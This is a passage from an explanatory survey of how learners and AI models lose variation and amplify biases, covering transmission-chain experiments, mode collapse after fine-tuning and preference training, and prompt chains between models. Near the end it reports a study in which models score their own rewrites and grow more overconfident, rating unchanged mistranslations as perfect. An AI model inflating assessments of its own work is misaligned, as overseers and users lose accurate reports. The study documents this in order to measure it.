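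Pairs who interact tend to repeat each other's recent choices, and some stop varying altogether. In one study, some participants thought they had a human partner but were communicating with a computer that never adapted and used the variants in the same proportions as the training data. They also became more regular, though none completely so. Copying can't explain this, because the computer was as variable as the training data. In related experiments, people who varied moved towards a partner who always used one form, but consistent partners rarely started to vary. So once a community has a few consistent speakers, conversation should help their form spread.

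Learning from several people can make regular patterns develop more slowly. Smith and colleagues tested this with 150 adults and a shorter version of the "fip" and "tay" language. Each generation was one person in ten chains and two people in another ten, where the researchers combined both people's answers to teach the next pair. The choice of marker came to depend on the noun in both kinds of chain, but significantly more slowly in the two-person chains, as the researchers' model of learning from several teachers had predicted. The overall variety of markers fell slowly in both, with no detectable difference between them.

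In half of the two-person chains, cartoon aliens showed which person had produced each sentence. The model had also predicted that learners who followed one speaker would develop consistent habits as quickly as people in single chains. Identifying the speakers made no detectable difference. Participants didn't know during training that they would later have to speak for one of the aliens, so they had little reason to keep track of who said what. With only five chains in each version, a modest effect could also have gone unnoticed.

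### Common phrases in English

Laboratory chains last only a few generations, so checking their predictions against real languages is useful. In *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning*, Morgan and Levy used Google Books counts to examine 594 English expressions of the form "X and Y". Some have a nearly fixed order, such as "bread and butter", which outnumbers "butter and bread" by 99 to 1. Others vary, such as "radio and television", which appears in that order 63% of the time. Morgan and Levy found that more common expressions tend to have a more consistent order.

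A phrase's word order can be consistent without following a general rule. English speakers usually put words for men before words for women, but they say "ladies and gentlemen". Common phrases are more likely to have fixed orders that break such rules, just as common verbs are more likely to be irregular.

The standard model doesn't predict a link with frequency, because the amount of data affects how fast a chain changes but not where it ends up. Morgan and Levy confirmed this in simulations where a general rule favoured one order 60% of the time and each generation heard the expression between 10 and 500 times.

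They then added a small bias in production. Each simulated speaker learned a preference as before, but made it slightly more extreme before speaking. At the first strength they tested, a preference of 60% became about 60.6%, whether the phrase was rare or common. With this bias, the long-run preferences became much more extreme for phrases that learners heard often.

This happens because learners in each generation weigh their expectation against the data they hear. Suppose the expectation counts as much as ten examples. If learners then hear ten real ones, the expectation gets half the weight and cancels most of the speaker's exaggeration. If they hear 500, it gets only 2%, so nearly all of the exaggeration reaches the next generation and speakers add to it again. At high frequencies, the model also produces phrases whose preferred order is the opposite of what the general rule predicts.

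With suitable settings, the model reproduces the overall pattern in the 594 expressions, in which many have a nearly fixed order and many others vary freely. Morgan and Levy fitted two adjustable settings to English at a single point in time, so the result shows that a production bias could explain the pattern but doesn't rule out other causes. For example, a phrase may become common partly because it is already a fixed expression. Still, a production bias agrees with the experiments in which adults remembered proportions fairly accurately and then spoke more consistently than they remembered.

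### Different causes with the same result

Chains make small biases visible but show much less about what those biases are. In *Learning Bias, Cultural Evolution of Language, and the Biological Evolution*, Smith (2011) describes two explanations for why adults seem to match probabilities when tested alone yet lose variation in chains. They may have only a slight preference for regular languages, whose effect grows along the chain because they always choose the most likely option. Or they may strongly expect regularity but set this expectation aside when they hear clear evidence of a mixture. Smith notes that the Berkeley results fit the second explanation somewhat better and that the experiment with plural markers fits both.

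Varying how much data each learner receives could help distinguish the two explanations, because in the simplest models the amount of data changes the long-run result only for learners who always choose the most likely option. Neither explanation includes a bias in production. Researchers would have to measure that bias separately, for instance by asking each participant what proportions they remember before the next person learns from their output.

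Even a prior that fits the data well doesn't identify a psychological cause. Reali and Griffiths say their prior could represent innate expectations about language, limited memory, or a general-purpose way of learning. It could also be an average over people who behave very differently, such as a minority who use one form consistently and a majority who reproduce the proportions in their input.

Whatever causes regularization, adults could have removed much of the inconsistency from early creoles, even though children regularize more than adults in single experiments. Smith and Wonnacott's chains consisted entirely of adults, and nearly all of the chains became consistent within five generations. Adults in real communities would probably have taken longer, since people there learn from many speakers at once. Children may still have done it faster, as Simon did in a single generation.

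## Experiments on whether a single AI model sharpens its training data

Researchers have to infer how people learn from what they produce, but they know a language model's training rule because they chose it. That rule rewards the model for copying the proportions in its training data. Suppose a text continues with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and nothing in the context predicts which. The table shows the average penalty per token for models that assign different probabilities to A.

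| Probability the model gives A | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 bits |
| 60% | 0.971 bits |
| 67% | 0.986 bits |
| 90% | 1.42 bits |
| 99% | 2.67 bits |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, where it equals the entropy of the pattern, but it hardly changes near that point. It is only 1.6% above the minimum at 67%, and 1.5% above it at 53%. Training strongly discourages a model from turning a 60/40 pattern into a rule, but it corrects small errors weakly, and about equally in both directions. A consistent tilt towards the common variant must have another cause, such as too little data, too small a model, the way software picks outputs, or later training.

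### Too little data

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a 60/40 pattern it is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and for a 90/10 pattern it is 82%. The paper proves that a model's collision probability differs from that of its target by no more than the square root of the model's excess penalty, measured with natural logarithms. As a model's penalty approaches the minimum, its variety must therefore approach that of its data.

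With limited data, a model falls short of the minimum, and the direction of the error depends on the case. Skobelev and colleagues considered many models, each trained on a different sample, and divided the average gap in collision probability into three terms:

average gap = variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

Here p is the true probability of each option, b is the models' average error on it, and the variance measures how much the models differ from one another. The first two terms can't be negative, so they make answers more alike, but the third can have either sign.

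If the models are right on average, only the variance among them raises the average collision probability, and this variance is the same thing as drift. If each model estimated a 60/40 pattern from ten examples, some would give A 50% and others 80%. Their average collision probability would be 56.8% instead of 52%, even though A's average share would still be 60%.

Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights produced output that was too varied when they had the least training data and too repetitive at most of the larger sample sizes.

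They then asked four existing models, with two to four billion weights each, to answer opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four gave answers that were too alike. On a typical question, two answers from the same model were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to agree as answers from two real respondents. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human rate of agreement on all three surveys. The fourth model, which had started close to that rate, first got worse, reaching 2.2 times the human rate on one survey before it recovered. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore reduce variety even when a larger amount restores it.

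When the same models wrote Python programs, two produced solutions more alike than people's, and two produced more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. This is good evidence that imitation has no built-in bias towards regularity. However, the results are medians over thousands of questions, and collision probability, like entropy, doesn't show which answers a model gives most often.

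### An artificial language in a prompt

Language models can also learn a pattern from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) used this ability to run an experiment on GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since superseded. Kathryn Schuler and colleagues had originally designed the experiment for children and adults.

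The language had nine nouns. In one version, five nouns took the plural ending "ka" and the other four each had an ending of their own. In the other, three took "ka" and six each had their own ending. The most frequent nouns took "ka", so it was the most common ending in both versions. Learners then formed plurals for six new nouns. The table shows how often they chose "ka".

| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
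|---|---|---|
| Share of "ka" in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

This tests whether learners treat the most common ending as a rule for new words. It doesn't test unpredictable variation, because each noun in the input always took the same ending. Schuler and colleagues tested the linguist Charles Yang's proposal that children adopt a rule for N words only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, which is 4.1 for nine words. Consistent with this proposal, the children applied "ka" to nearly all new nouns when it had four exceptions and to few when it had six.

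Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini matched probabilities as the adults did, and its averages are close to the input. But individual runs fell into two groups, with some using "ka" every time and others rarely or never, so many were much more regular than the input. The adults were divided in a similar way.

GPT-4o used "ka" less often than it had appeared in either version. Its rate fell sharply when there were more exceptions, as the children's did, but no run treated "ka" as a general rule by using it for every new noun. Ma and Xu set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, so it would have used "ka" every time if it had given "ka" a 60% probability on every new noun. Its low rates show that "ka" was seldom its first choice, but not what probability it gave "ka".

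The 15 runs in each condition also used only three orders of the training text, with five runs per order. At temperature 0, repeated runs on the same text should be nearly identical, so GPT-4o's results provide little more than three independent cases per condition. To find out whether a model sharpens unpredictable variation, researchers would need to show it something like the 60/40 determiners and either read its probabilities directly or sample from it at temperature 1.

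Asking a model to state the proportions is less reliable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which language models assign probabilities to 300 American airports as possible destinations. It cites work by Lovering and colleagues that found language models to be poorly calibrated when they handle numbers. If a model states a probability of 60% for an option, that figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model would choose it.

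### When the likelier label always wins

Researchers documented exaggerated patterns in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, years before chatbots became common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to label what people in photographs were doing and whether the person doing it was a man or a woman. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16% of the cooks in the system's labels for new ones. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's share and men's, before and after.)

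A system can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data even if it has learned the proportions perfectly, because it outputs only the highest-scoring label for each photograph. If a picture doesn't show clearly whether a cook is a man or a woman, "woman" has a 67% chance of being right, so the system chooses "woman" for every unclear picture. Suppose half the pictures are clear. The system then labels 33% of the cooks as men in the clear half and none in the unclear half, or 16.5% overall. That is very close to the result Zhao and colleagues found, although they didn't measure how many pictures were unclear.

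Amplification occurred for only about 46% of the activities, and the average shift over all activities was 5 percentage points. Activities that were already lopsided shifted more, by 7 points on average. People "tuning" something were men 88% of the time in the training data and 100% of the time in the predictions. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%.

Zhao and colleagues then made the system choose labels for all the new pictures together, keeping the share of men in each activity within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data where possible. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy and without retraining. Much of the exaggeration therefore arose when the system chose its labels.

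Besides depending on how the labels are chosen, amplification in classifiers can vary greatly during training. It appears mainly when a model can recognize a person's group more easily than the category it has to predict, perhaps because the group then becomes a convenient clue. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that a model can amplify a bias even when the groups in its data are the same size. The theory also correctly predicted that, in a test with coloured digits, longer training would make the model's bias smaller than the data's.

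Comparing a model's output with its training data can also mislead. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* describes tests of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation considerably. Most of the apparent amplification came from differences between the training captions, which often mention a person's gender, and the test prompts, which didn't.

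### Better play from flawed players

Always choosing the most likely option can be useful when there is a right answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can outperform the people it imitates. They proved that if each person contributes equally in every situation, a model that copies the group exactly can't outperform its best member, because the model's average result is the average of the members' results.

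Sampling from a model at a low temperature works like taking a vote. For example, three chess players might each understand two of three types of position, with a different weakness each. They always find the best move in the types they understand and pick one of ten moves at random in the other, so each player finds the best move 70% of the time. In any position, two players know the best move and the third has a one in ten chance of picking it, so a model that copies all three also plays it 70% of the time. Every other move has a probability of about 3%. At a temperature near zero, the model plays the best move every time.

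To test the idea, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on written records of online chess games. The models never saw a board or received the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't play above that level.

The gain came mostly from a few important positions, where avoiding a blunder can decide the game. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that the chess program Stockfish rated best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

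Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players make less varied mistakes. The moves in its training games were less varied, at least in positions common enough to measure. The explanation is plausible, but three groups of players are too few to establish it.

The method works only if people's errors differ. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model at a temperature near zero will make it every time. Like label selection with the cooks, a low temperature produces whatever the data favour, which is an improvement only when the majority is right.

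### Why preference training can favour typical answers

Preference optimization changes the probabilities themselves. In the standard version, the developers reward a model for answers that judges like and charge it for moving away from the original model:

maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the new model's, and r(y) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The best possible π follows in three steps.

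1. If π is the best choice, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The benefit of adding probability must therefore be the same for every answer.
2. That benefit is the derivative r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y)/β + another constant.
3. Taking exponentials gives π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

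If the judges like two answers equally, the formula multiplies both by the same factor, and a 60/40 split stays at 60/40. The formula therefore favours common answers only if the judges do.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges usually do, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. If the original model's probability is a rough measure of how typical an answer is, the reward becomes

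r(y) = true quality + α log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula from step 3 adds a factor of exp(α log π₀(y)/β), which is the same as π₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among equally good answers, this is the power rule that widens the leading variant's lead. A 60/40 split becomes 65/35 if α is half of β, 69/31 if they are equal, and 88/12 if α is four times β. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model (a smaller β) therefore strengthens the bias's effect.

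A real difference in quality can outweigh typicality bias. If α equals β and the rarer answer is better by enough to triple its odds, the common answer falls from 60% to 43%, because squaring its original odds of 1.5 gives 2.25, and dividing by three gives 0.75. Typicality bias has the most effect where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in a dataset of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt and having the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure typicality, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

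This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The researchers measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so the estimates can't go directly into the exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and if the more typical ones were clearer, some of the apparent bias was a fair judgment of quality.

Judges may not be the only cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. Without the penalty, a model does best by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if it leads by only 0.01 points. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, the same lead would raise that answer's odds by only about 10%.

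The penalty gives only limited protection, however. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. But that probability can be tiny. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores one point less than another, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of about 22,000.

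### How much variety disappears, and at which stage

Researchers disagree about which stage of training removes the most variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from every stage. The family includes Think models, trained to reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, trained to answer directly. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the original model's variety each stage removed or restored.

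| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) substantially reduced variety in the Instruct models but reduced it little in the Think models, which had already lost most of theirs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Six models that went straight from general training to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their variety. Preference optimization is therefore not always the main cause of lost variety, and reinforcement learning can cause little of it.

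The 62% loss doesn't mean that supervised fine-tuning sharpened its data either. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. If those solutions were alike, a model that copied them faithfully would also become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared each stage with the original model, not with the training examples, so their figures can't separate regularization from accurate learning of narrow data. Results from the Instruct models suggest that the data matter. Their fine-tuning started from the Think model after it had lost variety, used examples from more sources, and restored a median of 40% of the lost variety.

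*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A pattern that seems to originate in a model may therefore be copied from a small set of examples that few people see.

Other studies attribute most of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In one test, all of a model's answers after training meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed general instructions. The stage that reduces variety most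 appears to depend on the model, the data and the task.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Wrong answers differ from one another more than right ones do, and on a test of school mathematics, the original Olmo model got 56% of single attempts right while the Think model got 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it did not come from making fewer mistakes. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

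In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge chose the trained models' stories over the original model's more than 97% of the time. The stories' wording became more varied, so a test that only counted different words would not have shown that the stories had become more alike. For 16 answers to questions about contested values, the Think models lost 78% of their variety.

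### Variety that a different prompt can recover

A model that keeps giving one answer may still be able to produce others. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for a joke about coffee five times in a row and got the same one about a mugging each time. When they asked for five jokes with a probability for each, it gave five different ones. Across several models, this way of asking raised variety in poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They also report that the method recovered about two thirds of the original model's variety.

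The explanation is that a model asked for one joke is most likely to give the most typical one, while a model asked for several is most likely to give a varied list. The six-year-olds in the puppet experiment were somewhat similar, since they accepted both words but mostly said one. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made after training can't restore variety on their own, but the change they tested was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Variety stayed as low as before, and the models became less accurate on hard problems.

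Most of the gain in variety came from asking the model for a list, and the stated probabilities added less than the method's name suggests. On a scale from 0 to 100, jokes scored 30.0 for variety when researchers asked for them one at a time, 58.8 when they asked for five, and 62.5 when they asked for five with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. A varied list doesn't prove that a model has kept the proportions in its training data, because a request for five jokes implies that they should be different.

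The choice of prompt also affects how well the next model performs when it is trained on the output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems, had another model solve them, and trained smaller models on the solutions. Before this training, one of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B, averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests. Its average fell to 34.5% when GPT-4.1 had written the training problems one at a time, and rose to 45.5% when GPT-4.1 had written them five at a time, with probabilities.

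## Transmission chains in which models pass text to one another

Language models can form a transmission chain without any training. Researchers give a model some text, put its answer into a new prompt for the same model, and repeat. Each prompt contains only the instructions and the previous output. The weights stay fixed, so any trend along the chain must come from tendencies the model already had, from the instructions or from chance. Every generation is the same learner, with no memory carried over between prompts. This is closer to the assumptions of the mathematical models than a human chain, in which every generation is a different person. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, so their particular results are now of historical interest.

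### Using a chain to read out a prior

In theory, a long enough chain of Bayesian learners who sample from their beliefs converges to their prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this result to measure GPT-4's priors. For example, they gave it a man's current age and prompted it to predict his age at death. If the prediction was 80, they drew a new current age at random between 1 and 80 and used it in a new prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

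Zhu and Griffiths did the same for the earnings and running times of films, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. For all six quantities, the most common final answer matched the one from earlier chains of people. The full range of answers sometimes differed, especially for pharaohs. People overestimate pharaohs' reigns because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because they had the human results only as published graphs.

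They also asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and again found a prior that resembled people's. Here they could check whether the prior predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions, and it did, but hardly better than assuming every strength is equally likely. The correlation with GPT-4's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for proteins that switch genes on, and from 0.72 to 0.79 for those that switch them off.

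Chains also produced forecasts that GPT-4 tends to refuse to give when asked directly. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. No human chains exist for these questions, so interpreting the forecasts as GPT-4's beliefs depends on the assumption that it samples from those beliefs.

### Copying can look like a belief

The coin experiment shows how that assumption can fail. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of ten flips had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in 100. The answer set the chance of heads for the next ten flips. Over 12 steps the estimates moved towards 0% or 100%, which is consistent with a prior expectation that most coins always land the same way. Zhu and Griffiths thought this matched human behaviour, but the human chains that moved towards the extremes involved names for objects. When Reali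 and Griffiths ran human chains with coins, nine out of ten moved towards an even split.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no expectations about coins would produce the same result. If it is shown seven heads in ten flips, answers 70 in 100 and keeps copying this way, drift alone will eventually take the chain to all heads or all tails, where it stays. Over 12 rounds of ten flips, drift removes about 72% of the expected variation. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70%, so pure copying would have pushed estimates towards both extremes about equally.

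Cui and Yu tested six models at a temperature of 1, starting chains at different points to tell copying from sampling. The starting point should eventually stop affecting a chain that samples from a fixed prior, but it always affects a chain that copies.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the starting point matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
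| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoids predicting zero heads, so a chain can escape from all tails but not from all heads. If the model otherwise roughly copies its input, every chain will eventually end with all heads. The long-run result then depends on how the model handles one rare case, and probably doesn't reflect an expectation that coins always land heads. A test with ordinary mixed samples would miss this.

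When predicting lifespans, all the models reached similar results from any starting point. A model that only copied its input would have predicted that a man of 40 will die at 40, and none of them did. The same model can therefore behave like a copier in one task and like a learner with firm expectations in another.

Cui and Yu's test can be wrong in both directions. A chain can become independent of its starting point without sampling from a prior, for example when each learner reports its average estimate, but such a chain generally doesn't converge to the prior. A chain of learners that do sample can also seem to depend on its starting point if it is too short.

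Researchers can test more directly, without a long-run result, whether a model learns from its prompt in a Bayesian way. Suppose a model has seen seven heads in ten flips and gives heads a 70% chance. Researchers let it generate further flips and add them to the prompt. These flips contain no new information about the coin, so although a Bayesian learner's estimate may move in any single run, its average over many runs must stay at 70%, a requirement called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that models had this property over short sequences but drifted over longer ones, and concludes that their learning from prompts is not Bayesian in those settings. This is a serious problem for using chains to infer a model's priors, because a chain consists of repeated learning from self-generated data.

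If a model doesn't sample from its beliefs, the end of a chain still shows what text turns into under the instructions used in that chain. But researchers can't infer from it what the model expects, or what it would do with a different task.

### Chains that settle on one rule

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, also treat prompt chains as Bayesian iterated learning, but they assume that each learner picks the most probable hypothesis. They prove that such a chain ends at a peak of the prior. It can therefore turn a bias into a certainty, whereas a chain of learners that sample hypotheses according to their probability reveals the bias at its existing strength.

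Ren and colleagues apply their proof to language models by arguing that a model reading examples in effect picks the most likely explanation for them and writes more examples that fit it. This is a strong assumption, because a Bayesian model that samples its output at a temperature of 1 would behave as if it had picked an explanation at random, in proportion to its probability. The two descriptions match only when the examples make one explanation much more probable than the others.

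One experiment used a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. Each object could turn it on, not turn it on, or be undetermined, which makes 243 possible rules. A model saw a few examples, worked out a rule and wrote new examples for the next generation. By the sixth generation, the model's probabilities were concentrated on far fewer rules, and their entropy eventually fell almost to zero. A lower temperature sped this up.

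Ren and colleagues also introduced a bias. They named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the model more likely to guess that the screen didn't turn on the light. They tested six strengths of this hint. When the true rule provided weak evidence against the bias, the model's final answer for the screen was almost certain to be "off" in five of the six versions. Stronger evidence limited the bias. Every generation's prompt included the hint, so each generation's output reflected the hint itself as well as what earlier generations had passed on.

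In another version, the right answer for the screen was "off", and Ren and colleagues added a check at the end of each generation. Either the model or an outside program tested the proposed rule against the eight original examples, and the model then revised it. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model | Check | Original examples explained, out of 8 | Final rule had the screen off | Screen off and all 8 explained |
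|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | By the model | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | By a program | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| | By the model | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | By a program | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |

Without a check, the bias grew and the rules fit the original examples less well. The program's check helped both models, but Claude 3 Haiku was worse at finding the right rule when it checked its own work. There were only ten rules to find, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both checks also reintroduced the original data in every generation, which an ordinary chain doesn't do.

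In a third experiment, a model invented acronyms, using 20 acronyms from the previous generation as examples. Models tend to prefer common words. In chains that began with 20% to 50% common words, the share rose to more than 90%. In the chain that began with 10%, the share reached 44%.

Filtering the examples can push a chain in a direction it wouldn't have taken otherwise. When Ren and colleagues passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, between 22% and 50% of the model's new acronyms were common words. They describe this as lower than at the start, but that was true for only one of the five starting mixes in their main results. The filter slowed the bias considerably but didn't remove it, since the model kept producing common words even when its examples contained none. Favouring long acronyms among the common ones raised the average length to between five and eight letters.

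### Stories and news reports

Most text that models exchange has no hidden rule to discover. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts, including stories and scientific abstracts, through chains of 50 steps. They tested six models on three tasks: rephrasing each text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it. They ran five chains for every combination of model, task and text, and used software to measure each version's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

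Perez and colleagues wanted to know whether different texts ended up alike. For each property they fitted a straight line to the starting and final values:

final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between 0 and 1, applying the formula repeatedly leads to I/(1 − s) from any starting point. They call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 on a scale of positivity from −1 to 1, the attractor is 0.5 and its strength is 0.8. After one application, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 1 moves to 0.6.

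Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Among the properties, attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to nearly zero. Among the tasks, it was weakest when models had to rephrase a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. A further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instructions allowed showed the same pattern. Models also differed in the direction of change, as GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o mini made them longer.

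The output after one step was often a poor predictor of the output at the end of the chain. When the models wrote texts inspired by the ones they received, Mistral 7B's were at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine generations Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

An attractor's strength measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, and a task such as continuing a story doesn't require much of the starting text to be preserved. The final texts could still vary widely around a strong attractor. A single line also can't describe results that gather around two values. With both Llama models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, so the calculated attractor may lie between them, where there are few texts.

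A higher temperature makes individual answers more varied, but it can also make a chain lose features of its source text faster. It made attraction stronger for rephrasing and taking inspiration, probably because the model strayed further from the original at each step. In the light puzzle, a higher temperature slowed the loss of variety.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found similar convergence in *Lost Before Translation*. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran each version through 100 chains of 100 steps. At each step, they told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent. On a ten-point scale of certainty, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended at about 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. Tentative texts became more confident, and overconfident texts became less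 so.

Other details disappeared entirely. About nine of the 26 pieces of information in an invented news report about libraries survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but quotations and hedged statements rarely lasted more than a few steps. A text about data privacy set out three views, and on average fewer than one remained. The share of texts that still mentioned trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. People who read the final versions found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. The news and privacy results each come from a single source text.

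The instructions probably contributed to these losses, since asking a model to pass on "the important parts" allows it to cut the rest. The news report shrank from 195 words to about 50. One version of the telephone game in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) is better for studying such losses because it only asks the model to relay the message, without requiring accuracy.

### Models that grade their own rewrites

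A chain can also consist of one model repeatedly revising its own answer. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate texts, write sentences containing given words, and solve mathematics problems. Each model criticized and rewrote its answer for up to ten rounds, keeping a new version only if it gave that version a higher score. Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the answers.

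Translations were scored from −25 to 0. For three of the models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini, one graduate student rated 50 English translations from Yoruba before and after ten rounds. Self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points in GPT-4, from 19.6 to 21.9 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 9.6 to 17.6 in Gemini. The translations hadn't measurably improved, although their automatic fluency ratings had.

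One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed the disease. GPT-4 and the human rater both scored this translation −11. After two rewrites, the translation had the same mistakes in slightly different words. The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

The rule for keeping rewrites would produce some of this increase in self-bias in any judge that makes mistakes. If a model's scores contain random errors and it keeps only the rewrites that score higher, it will accumulate versions it has overrated. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. Models chose the best of several translations without rewriting them, and self-bias generally rose with the number of candidates. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

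There is also some evidence of a real preference. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from another system, then overrated them after paraphrasing them in their own style. Self-bias levelled off after about five rounds in the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones. Feedback from a separate program reduced the bias and improved the translations, but the program could see the correct translation, which real users seldom have.

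### Invented languages with people and models

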